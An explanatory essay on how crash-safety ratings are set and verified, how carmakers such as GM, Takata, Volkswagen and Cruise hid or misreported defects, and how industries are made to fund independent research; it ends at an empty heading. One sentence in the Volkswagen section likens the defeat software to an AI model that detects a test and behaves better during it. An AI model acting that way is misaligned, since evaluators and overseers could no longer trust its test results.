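In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Almost every new car was doing well in the older IIHS frontal test, which uses 40% of the front, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. An IIHS study had found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly injured these drivers were "small overlap" crashes, such as when a front corner hits a tree or another car.

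IIHS buys the cars it tests from dealers, so a maker can't send a specially strengthened one. A maker that wants a test outside the regular schedule has to repay IIHS for the car. Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* explains that a maker may request such a test when IIHS changes its award criteria and the maker wants another chance to qualify.

In IIHS's small overlap frontal test, technicians weigh and measure the car, then belt a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat. They put greasepaint on its head, knees and lower legs to mark whatever it hits. The car hits a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph. The *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2016) allows an error of 0.6 mph in the speed and one percentage point in the overlap, the share of the car's width that strikes the barrier.

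The crash is hard on the car because the barrier misses the parts designed to crumple, which are mostly in the middle half of the front. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. It can push the wheel into the footwell.

Engineers then judge the dummy's readings, its movements, and how far the car's structure caved in. They take 32 measurements from the dummy. For the head, they calculate a head injury criterion (HIC) from how sharply it slowed down and for how long. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) rates an HIC of up to 560 as good, up to 700 as acceptable, up to 840 as marginal and anything higher as poor. It rates breastbone compression of up to 50 mm as good and more than 75 mm as poor.

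A dummy of one size can't show what would happen to a shorter driver sitting closer to the wheel, so engineers also measure how far ten points on the inside of the car and the door frame moved, and study the film and the greasepaint. If the dummy's head slid off the airbag without hitting anything, the head readings may be low, but another driver's head might hit something.

The car starts with a clean record and collects demerits for each of six parts that is less than good.

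| Part of the score | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck; chest (each) | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure; thigh and hip; restraints and movement (each) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Leg and foot | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A car with a total of 0 to 3 demerits is rated good overall, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. A poor result for the head or chest alone makes the overall rating poor. A poor result for the legs adds only 4 demerits, since leg injuries seldom kill. A car rated acceptable in all six parts gets 11 demerits, so its overall rating is marginal.

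IIHS had to decide how much a poor result for the legs should count relative to a poor result for the head, because crash data alone can't determine these weights. But it publishes the weights, the drawings of the barrier and a calculator for the score, so a carmaker that disagrees with its rating can at least see how IIHS reached it.

### How the US government awards stars

NHTSA's frontal test crashes the full width of the car's front into a rigid wall at 35 mph. This strains the structure less than the IIHS test does, but it demands more of the belts and airbags because the car stops more suddenly. NHTSA also runs two side crash tests and a rollover assessment.

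The agency turns each dummy reading into a probability of injury, using curves that researchers based largely on crash tests with human cadavers. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives the formulas. For the head it is

P(head injury) = Φ((ln HIC − 7.45231) / 0.73998),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An HIC of 430 gives a 3% risk of a serious head injury. An HIC of 700 gives 11%.

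Suppose a driver dummy's readings imply a 3% risk for the head, 5% for the neck, 4% for the chest and 1% for the thigh and knee. NHTSA treats the four injuries as independent and calculates the chance of at least one of them:

1 − (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99) = 0.124, or 12.4%.

It then divides this risk by a baseline of 15%, the average risk to drivers of 2008 models in the frontal test. The result, 0.124 / 0.15 = 0.83, earns four stars.

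| Combined risk of injury | Risk divided by 15% | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 0.67 | 5 |
| 10% to under 15% | 0.67 to under 1.00 | 4 |
| 15% to under 20% | 1.00 to under 1.33 | 3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 1.33 to under 2.67 | 2 |
| 40% or more | 2.67 or more | 1 |

If the maker improved the belts enough to cut the chest risk from 4% to 1%, the combined risk would fall to 9.7% and the driver's seat would get five stars.

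NHTSA's overall score weights frontal crashes at 5/12, side crashes at 4/12 and rollovers at 3/12, to match how often belted people are hurt in each. A car with relative risks of 0.83 in frontal crashes, 0.60 in side crashes and 0.90 in rollovers would score 0.77, or four stars.

The calculation is less exact than it looks. A crash violent enough to break a driver's ribs is also more likely to injure the head, so the four risks aren't independent, and the true chance of at least one injury is probably below 12.4%. The curve for the neck is also odd, because it gives a risk of 3.8% for a neck under no load, more than a third of the 10% that a five-star car may have.

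If a door opens or fuel leaks during the test, NHTSA puts a warning symbol next to the star rating but leaves the rating unchanged. Under the IIHS rules, a serious fuel leak can lower the car's overall rating to poor. A small car with five stars in the frontal test isn't necessarily safer than a large one with four, because hitting a wall is like hitting a car of the same weight, and on the road the small car may hit a truck.

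The fixed baseline is the bigger problem for buyers. NHTSA meant to keep it unchanged so that people could compare cars from different years, and promised to consult the public before changing it. But this means a car can earn five stars by having less than two-thirds of the average risk of a 2008 model, even if most of its current rivals do just as well. The earlier star scale had already become less useful for telling new cars apart. Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test, compared with 98% of the 2007 models.

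### When the maker runs the test

In 2008 NHTSA considered letting carmakers test their own cars and publish the star ratings, which would have been quicker and covered more models. It decided against this, partly because a carmaker could run several tests and report only the best one, much as a drug company can hide its failed trials. The carmaker would also know which car it was about to crash, and the agency didn't have the staff to monitor every carmaker's laboratory.

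IIHS accepts some tests run by carmakers. A carmaker that redesigns a model can submit film, photographs and sensor data, which IIHS checks before assigning the rating. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) allowed this mainly for companies with a track record. IIHS itself still ran the driver-side small-overlap test on completely new models, all the headlight tests, and the updated version of its older frontal test. IIHS destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating, so outsiders can't recheck them.

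The Jeep Wrangler is an example of why somebody has to repeat carmakers' own tests. Its maker, then Fiat Chrysler, submitted a small-overlap test in which the car stayed upright. When IIHS ran the test itself, the Wrangler tipped onto its side. Fiat Chrysler blamed the way IIHS had attached the car to the towing system, so IIHS changed the method and repeated the test, but the car tipped over again. IIHS published the results in 2020. In March 2026, IIHS announced in a news release that the four-door Wrangler had stayed upright.

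IIHS's policy still seems reasonable, provided it repeats enough of the tests. Crashing every version of every car would be expensive, and a carmaker that expects occasional checks has good reason not to submit a lucky result.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

IIHS has compared its ratings with what happened to people in real crashes, since a good score would be of little use if it predicted only how a car performs in the same test.

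| IIHS test | Cars rated good compared with cars rated poor |
|---|---|
| Older frontal test (40% overlap) | 46% lower risk of the driver dying in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
| Original side test | 70% lower risk of the driver dying in a left-side crash |
| Driver-side small overlap | 12% lower risk of the driver dying in a frontal crash |
| Roof strength | 34% lower risk of death or serious injury in a rollover |
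| Head restraints and seats | 15% lower rate of neck injuries in rear impacts |

The side crash test has the best evidence. Drivers' risk of death was 49% lower in cars rated marginal than in cars rated poor, 64% lower in those rated acceptable and 70% lower in those rated good. The risk would be unlikely to fall with each better rating if the test measured something irrelevant.

The 12% for small-overlap crashes is a fall in deaths across all frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records don't show which frontal crashes were small-overlap ones. If about a quarter of the deaths came from small-overlap crashes and the ratings made no difference to the rest, a 12% fall overall would mean a fall of nearly half in the crashes that the test imitates. That estimate is probably too high, since a stronger cabin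 is likely to help in other frontal crashes too.

The researchers allowed for the type and weight of the vehicle and for differences among drivers. But good-rated cars tend to be newer designs than poor-rated ones, and other improvements in those designs may account for part of the 12%. IIHS also has an interest in finding that its own tests work. The side-impact results are large and consistent enough that neither problem is likely to account for them.

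### From the Rover 100 to stronger cabins

Ratings can save lives even if few people read them, as long as carmakers believe that buyers do. The most famous example is the Rover 100, a small British car whose design dated from 1980. In Euro NCAP's first round of tests, in 1997, its cabin collapsed and it protected adults less well than any other small car tested. British news media covered the results widely. Sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making the car around the end of the year.

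The Rover was an old model near the end of production, so the test probably only hastened its withdrawal. The rest of the industry's reaction is better evidence of the test's effect. Carmakers complained that the test was so severe that no car could ever earn four stars for occupant protection, but Volvo's S40 did so about five months later.

Something similar happened to expensive cars in America in 2012, when only 3 of 11 luxury and near-luxury models were rated good or acceptable in the first small-overlap crash tests (Claims Journal, 2012). The Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor, though their makers presumably had the money and engineers to do better. Carmakers then strengthened the cabins and footwells and changed the belts and airbags. By 2023, virtually every new car that IIHS tested was rated good.

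IIHS has seen this pattern many times. When it began side tests in 2003, only about one in five vehicles was rated good, but nearly all current designs pass that original test. IIHS then made the test harder by raising the barrier's weight from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. Because energy rises with weight and the square of speed, the new barrier hits the car with about 80% more energy. Rating programs have to keep making their tests harder, because carmakers have no reason to improve on a test that every car passes.

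### Protecting only what gets tested

Carmakers know exactly how the test is run, so they can also raise a car's score without improving the car as much as buyers think. The small-overlap test covered only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor.

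Some carmakers had strengthened only the driver's side, which hit the barrier in the test. They may have meant to fix the other side at the next full redesign, and strengthening one side still made the car safer. But a passenger whose family chose the car for its rating got much less protection than the driver. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and most cars now rate good on both sides.

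Back seats had a similar problem. For more than 25 years, the older frontal test had a dummy only in the driver's seat, and carmakers improved the front of the cabin much faster than the back. In 2022, IIHS added a smaller dummy behind the driver. Of the first 15 small SUVs it tested this way, two were rated good and nine poor, although current cars were easily passing the original test.

A crash test can also miss a danger because the vehicles on the road have changed. NHTSA's side test uses a moving barrier that dates from the early 1980s, when most vehicles were ordinary cars. The front of the barrier is lower than the dummies' heads, so the test can't show what happens when the hood of an SUV comes through the window. IIHS started its own side test, with a taller barrier, partly for this reason.

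Even the test with the taller barrier missed some weaknesses. NHTSA's 2008 notice compares six models in the IIHS side test and in a new government test in which the car slides sideways into a pole. All six had good head protection in the IIHS test, but two far exceeded the pole test's head injury limit of 1,000, with readings of 3,464 for the Honda Pilot and 5,694 for the Nissan Quest. The other four stayed below the limit. Honda and Nissan may not have designed their cars only for the barrier test, but a buyer who relied on the good rating would not have known about the weakness. People who rely on published comparisons of AI models could likewise miss weaknesses that those comparisons don't test for.

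Testers probably do better to publish the rules, vary the tests and study real crashes for whatever the tests have missed than to keep the tests secret. Makers need several years to redesign a car and can't aim for a standard they haven't seen. IIHS found both the small-overlap problem and the neglect of back seats by studying real crashes.

### Newer programs and driver assistance

In late 2024, NHTSA decided to expand its program. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* on pedestrians adds a check of how badly the front of a car would injure someone it hits. Most of the methods come from Euro NCAP, which had rated pedestrian protection since 1997. NHTSA will identify the models that meet a minimum level of pedestrian protection, without giving them stars for it. It also added four driver-assistance features to the program, including automatic braking for pedestrians and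 systems that keep a car in its lane.

The agency planned to start with 2026 models, but in September 2025 it postponed the changes to the 2027 models, after car makers asked for more time. Americans had already waited more than 25 years longer than Europeans for a pedestrian safety rating, though one more year is short by the standards of car design.

In 2026, Euro NCAP made what it called the largest revision of its rating system since 2009 (Euro NCAP, 2025). Cars now get scores for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash, such as how easily rescuers can get people out. The idea of dividing a crash into stages comes from William Haddon, the doctor who remade IIHS. Euro NCAP will update the tests every three years, so carmakers will have less time to get used to them.

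Driver-assistance systems are harder to rate than a car's structure, because a system that scores well on a test track helps only if it also works on real roads and drivers leave it on. A speed warning that reads every sign on the track can still get the limit wrong on ordinary roads, so Euro NCAP will check speed-limit information on real roads for the first time, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that several of Euro NCAP's changes respond to drivers' complaints, including about annoying warnings.

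There is good evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. IIHS finds that it halves police-reported front-to-rear crashes, and that systems that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. But IIHS hasn't yet shown that cars with good ratings for these systems crash less than cars with poor ones. Its first pedestrian tests, in 2019, took place only in daylight, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark. IIHS later found that most available systems worked badly at night, and it added a night test in 2022.

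There is less evidence for partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. In March 2024 IIHS rated 14 such systems on their safeguards, such as whether they notice that the driver has stopped paying attention. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. IIHS had found little evidence that these systems prevent crashes, so it rated how well they limit the harm from a driver's inattention rather than how much safety they add.

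## Reporting known defects: what car makers told regulators

Crash tests measure how well a new car protects people in a collision, but they don't reveal faults that emerge in everyday driving, such as an ignition switch that slips out of position. Carmakers usually learn of these faults first, through complaints, warranty claims and lawsuits, so US law requires them to report the faults to regulators.

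### Five days, and the Firestone tires

A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must tell NHTSA within five working days. The five days begin when the company determines that the defect is safety-related, according to the facts GM admitted in 2015, which prosecutors attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. At GM, only a committee of three vice presidents could make that decision. A company that keeps calling a fault an annoyance can put off reporting it for years. Congress set no criminal penalty for late reporting, so prosecutors have to charge another crime, such as fraud.

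Firestone's tire recall in 2000 showed the weakness of this rule. The company recalled about 6.5 million tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, because the treads could peel off at speed. NHTSA eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had already replaced tires in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, but it didn't have to tell NHTSA about repairs abroad. In 1998, Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, had told the agency about 21 tread failures, but it did not follow them up.

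Congress responded that November with the TREAD Act, according to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*. Carmakers must now report foreign recalls and send NHTSA "early warning" data every quarter. NHTSA says the data include claims and notices of deaths and injuries, counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, and field reports, which are accounts of failures sent to the company by its staff, dealers and others. A company must send this data whether or not it thinks anything is wrong, so in principle NHTSA can spot a defect that the company has not recognized or admitted.

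### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2001 GM specified that turning the key of a new small car from "run" to "accessory" should take a torque of at least 15 newton-centimeters. A 300-gram weight hanging from the end of a 5-centimeter lever exerts about that much, so even a switch that met the specification would not have been stiff. The switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests. The engineer in charge, Raymond DeGiorgio, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. GM put it in the Saturn Ion from 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004.

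Drivers soon complained that the engine cut out when a knee brushed the keys. GM opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". It later rejected a new key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The new head had a small hole for the key ring instead of a long slot, so the keys would have hung closer to the center and exerted less torque.

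In February 2005, GM warned dealers of a possible "stall" in a notice that told them to advise customers to take unneeded items off their key chains, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). Later that year, GM replaced the notice with a bulletin that left out the word "stall", so a dealer who searched the bulletins for that word would not have found it. GM admits in the U.S. Attorney's Office documents that a senior manager removed the word to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Only about 430 customers got the free key insert the bulletin offered.

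The engineers classed stalling as a matter of "customer convenience" (the Valukas report's phrase, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*). They therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money. They overlooked that the switch also cut power to the airbag controller, so the airbags would not open if a car stalled and then crashed. In July 2004 a mother of three died in an Ion whose airbags had not opened.

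In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stiffer switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with cars built after about 2006, but they couldn't understand why because the records showed the same switch throughout. The Valukas report concluded that GM would probably have recalled the cars earlier if others there had known of the change, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014).

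Keith Young of the Wisconsin State Patrol connected the Cobalt's ignition switch to its airbags' failure to open years before GM did. Investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers, he found the key in the accessory position and the airbags unopened, then found five complaints about Cobalt switches on NHTSA's website (MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014)). He filed his report in February 2007, and researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that April. GM's engineers reached it in the spring of 2012, after using fish-weighing scales from a bait shop to measure the switches of scrapped cars.

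By then GM's lawyers had been handling the crashes as separate claims for years. By early 2011 some of them knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch. GM settled one of these cases, over the death of a nursing student in Tennessee, about three months after an engineer explained the anomaly to the lawyers. In a Georgia case in April 2013, the family's attorney showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an early and a later switch with visibly different parts inside. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change, then took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM settled the case for $5 million in August, after its outside lawyers warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective.

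GM still did not announce a recall until February 7, 2014, about 20 months after it learned that the switch could disable the airbags. The recall covered about 700,000 cars at first and soon more than two million. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man had died in Quebec in a Cobalt whose airbag did not open. At a meeting that November, GM staff told NHTSA that the company took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a problem entered its formal process. The switch had entered that process two days before the meeting, and GM took 87 days to decide.

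### Deaths, penalties and blame

GM acknowledged 15 deaths linked to the switch. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg received 4,343 claims and accepted 399 (Fortune, 2015). The fund's final count was 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and it paid out $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015). Its death count is probably closer to the truth than GM's, since many of the families' claims concerned crashes that GM had not connected with the switch.

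NHTSA fined GM $35 million in 2014, the most the law then allowed. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an outside monitor, and in return prosecutors deferred one charge of wire fraud and one of concealing the defect from NHTSA. The monitor's tasks included checking how GM shared evidence from lawsuits with the people who decided on recalls, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. General Motors Company*. Prosecutors charged no employees.

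People still disagree about how much of the delay was deliberate. Anton Valukas told the Senate that the engineers had argued over costs because they "did not consider it a safety issue", and that the investigators later showed no urgency (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas's report had found no cover-up by the company and no employee who traded safety for cost (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*). The Center for Auto Safety called this damage control, because more than 300 safety recalls across the industry had been for stalling (*CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*).

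The critics have the better argument about stalling. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The faulty ignition switch also cut the power steering. GM's decisions in 2005 may be explained by its not knowing that the switch could disable the airbags, but that can't explain the 20-month delay after the spring of 2012.

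GM paid for the Valukas investigation, and Valukas's law firm also represented the company in its deal with prosecutors, so the investigation was hardly independent. But GM gave his team full access to its staff and files, and the team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents, which no outsider could have done without a subpoena.

### What NHTSA did with the warnings

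The early-warning rules were supposed to catch a case like this, and GM did file reports. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM on the recalled models between 2003 and 2013.

Carmakers had to sort these reports under 24 codes, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts. When a GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled after a knee knocked the key, GM filed the report under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar report about another model under "Electrical" and a bulletin about the fault under "Steering". GM coded the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed systems, though the trooper's report was among the supporting documents. Two NHTSA employees reviewed those documents in 2007, and neither noted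 what the trooper had said about the switch.

NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it to check early-warning data. The head of its defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on the "honor system". NHTSA staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire". Honda left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports over roughly a decade. NHTSA staff had asked about inconsistencies in those reports in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no action until Honda admitted the omissions in October 2014.

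The rules had given NHTSA far more information than its staff could read, and the agency did little better with owners' complaints. One employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day and spent about half the day on other work, which left about 45 seconds for each complaint.

### Takata's test data

Takata made airbag inflators, the metal canisters that fill the bag with gas. Some used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and burn so fast that the canister bursts and sprays metal at the driver. NHTSA has confirmed at least 28 deaths in the United States, and recalls there cover about 67 million inflators.

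Takata hid the problem from its customers as well as from the regulator. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud and admitted that, from about 2000, its employees had given carmakers test reports with bad results removed or changed. It agreed to pay $1 billion, most of it to the carmakers. A carmaker that relied on a supplier's data could therefore honestly sign a declaration that its car was safe when it was not.

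Former Takata employees told *The New York Times* about suppressed tests in 2014. In 2015 Honda reviewed Takata's internal documents, announced that Takata seemed to have manipulated test data, and stopped using Takata inflators in new models. Ten carmakers hired the rocket company Orbital ATK to find out why the inflators burst.

### The Pinto memo

The story of the Ford Pinto, the most famous case of a carmaker hiding a defect, is partly legend. The Pinto was a small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could puncture it. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos, and that Ford had calculated it would be cheaper to accept the deaths than to fix the car.

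The calculation is real. It compares $137 million for safety improvements with $49.5 million in benefits:

12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

(180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 burn injuries × $67,000) + (2,100 burned vehicles × $700) = $49.5 million

But the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not the Pinto's tank. Ford wrote it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on such leaks. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in a year, and the $200,000 for a life was NHTSA's own figure, not Ford's estimate of what it would have to pay victims' families. Regulators have to put a price on a life, cold as that sounds, whenever they decide how much safety to require.

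Schwartz also found that the official count of deaths in rear-end Pinto fires was 27. The legend has lasted anyway, and about two decades later a WardsAuto columnist had to correct a piece that repeated it. Schwartz did not clear Ford completely. The Pinto did somewhat worse than comparable cars in rear-end fires, and Ford's tests had shown fuel leaking in crashes at around 20 miles an hour. Those tests became public largely through lawsuits. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978 under pressure from NHTSA.

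### How a $69,387 contract caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed every official emissions test in the United States. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked for proposals to test European diesels on American roads. European regulators were struggling with diesels that were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University center that won the contract, the ICCT wanted to show those regulators that low emissions were feasible. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT expected the American versions to be clean and wasn't looking for fraud.

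The center proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and got $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The money paid for tests of three cars between March and May 2013. The researchers fitted the cars with a portable system that measured their exhaust on the road (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). The routes covered the kinds of driving common in California's big cities, and one car also went nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. For comparison, the researchers ran two of the cars on rollers in a state laboratory (ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*).

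Both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides when tested on rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment or the demands of road driving were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

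The laboratory tests had missed this because Volkswagen's software could detect them. In these tests, the car runs on rollers, nobody turns the steering wheel, and the speed follows a published schedule. Under these conditions, the software turned the emission controls fully on, much as an AI model that detects a test might behave better during it. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the trick. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) retested only a few dozen cars a year, all in its laboratory. It had caught truck engine makers in a similar scheme in 1998, but afterwards it used portable equipment mainly on trucks.

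The outside researchers found the discrepancy but could not prove its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulators retested them and found emissions still too high. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating on September 3, 2015, only after the regulators threatened to block sales of the 2016 diesels. The case covered about half a million cars in the United States, according to the ICCT. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties alone.

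### What gave each case away

| Case | The sign | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Firestone | A cluster of similar insurance claims | An insurer's analyst |
| GM | Key in "accessory" and airbags unopened; different switches with one part number | A state trooper and university researchers; a victim's lawyer and engineer |
| Takata | Burst inflators; test reports that didn't match internal data | Former employees; a customer |
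| Pinto | Fires after rear-end crashes; the company's own crash tests | Victims' lawyers and journalists |
| Volkswagen | Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road | University engineers, then state regulators |

The regulator was not the first to see the sign of a defect in any of these cases. The people who saw it first usually had physical evidence and some reason to examine it closely. Lawyers were especially useful because a court can force a company to hand over documents and its engineers to testify under oath. But lawyers start work only after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement can end their search just as it starts to produce results.

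In 2015, Congress tried to encourage insiders to report defects by promising them a share of the penalties. NHTSA paid the first award, more than $24 million, in 2021 to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was too slow to recall faulty engines.

### The carmakers' side

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, without an NHTSA investigation, and most of these never become scandals. GM told NHTSA that in 2012 it took an average of 84 days to go from identifying a problem to carrying out the recall. But the share of recalls that companies start is a poor measure of their honesty. GM's ignition switch recall would count as company-started, because NHTSA never opened an investigation of the switch before the recall.

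The argument about hindsight is stronger. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled GM models over eleven years, of which only 72 mentioned an injury and 3 mentioned a death. In 2011 the agency compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for injuries but fourth for deaths. An investigator with time for only one case could reasonably have chosen another car. NHTSA had also agreed with GM in 2005 that a stall was not always a safety defect.

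Outsiders can raise false alarms too. In 1986 the television program *60 Minutes* reported that Audi's 5000 sedan accelerated by itself. NHTSA concluded in 1989 that drivers had mostly pressed the wrong pedal, but by 1991 Audi's American sales had fallen from about 74,000 a year to about 12,000. A company therefore has good reason to want proof before it announces a defect. That is also a reason to give the regulator the raw reports early, so that the company is not the only judge of the proof.

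### Crashes without a driver

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and many of those involving advanced driver assistance. At first they had one day to report serious crashes. The order covers individual crashes, so a company can't wait to report one until it has decided whether there is a defect.

Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM owned, broke this rule after a crash in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, employees played a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted the video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that more than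 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings.

California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these payments, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

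In April 2025 NHTSA relaxed the rule, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The extra time matters much less than whether a report is complete. That August the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA had fewer people to check such explanations, because it lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 through layoffs and buyouts. It still opened large cases, including an investigation in October 2025 of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights while using driver-assistance software. The same month it opened an inquiry into Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order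 recalls, started its own inquiry into Waymo in January 2026. Much of the evidence against Waymo came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 violations with cameras on its buses.

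## Making an industry pay for research it does not control

Outside researchers often have far less money than the industry they study. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen had $69,387, which came from a non-profit group. One answer is compelled funding, which an industry must pay by law or settlement for research it does not control. The tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research had a board of academics, but the companies could bypass the board when funding research. Later schemes tried to prevent this, with mixed success.

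| Scheme | Industry money | Who picks the projects | What ends the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute (1980) | Half of its core budget | A committee with no sponsors' staff | A sponsor stops paying |
| California's research program (1988) | 5% of a 25-cent tax on each pack | The University of California | Falling cigarette sales |
| Flight attendants' institute (1997) | $300 million | Its own board | The institute spends it all |
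| Truth Initiative (1998) | About $1.7 billion scheduled by 2008 | Its own board | A market-share clause |
| Federal tobacco fees (2009) | $712 million a year for all tobacco regulation | NIH, on topics the FDA sets | An act of Congress |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (2017) | $80 million a year, pledged | Its own board | The company's agreement with the foundation |

### Setting the sum

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, even though tobacco companies had spent about $21 million opposing it. The measure reserved 5% of the new revenue, or 1.25 cents a pack, for research. Californians were buying roughly 2.5 billion packs a year, so research would get about $31 million a year. The companies had no say in the amount. But the fund shrinks as people quit smoking, while former smokers continue to get ill for decades.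 In 2016 voters raised the tax by another $2 a pack and gave research a share of that revenue too.

A settlement can set a fixed sum. Flight attendants sued the cigarette makers in 1991 over illnesses they blamed on smoke in aircraft cabins, and in 1997 the companies agreed to pay $300 million for what became the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute. The attendants got no money, though they kept the right to sue individually. The institute put flight attendants on its board and paid for research centers at several universities. The companies couldn't take the money back if they disliked the results, though the institute had no reason to expect more. In 2010 lawyers for some of the attendants went to court over how the institute was spending the money.

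Congress set the federal tobacco fees in a 2009 law. According to FDA's *Section 919 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the total started at $85 million and rose to $712 million in 2019, where it remains. The law divides this total among types of product and then among companies by market share. Unlike drug companies, which help negotiate their fees every five years, tobacco companies have no such chance to negotiate.

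Fixing the sum and the payers in law also has drawbacks. Prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so $712 million now buys roughly a fifth less. The law charges only the makers of six kinds of product. E-cigarette makers pay nothing, although FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, the agency's report to Congress for fiscal 2025, says e-cigarettes make up "a sizable portion" of the tobacco center's work. Makers of premium cigars won a court case that frees them from the fee, and the agency collected only $698.8 million in fiscal 2025.

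Smokers probably pay for much of this through higher prices. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised theirs by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the 1998 settlement with the states. Higher prices are hard on smokers, many of whom are poor, but they also persuade some people to quit, and they don't change who controls the research.

### Choosing the projects

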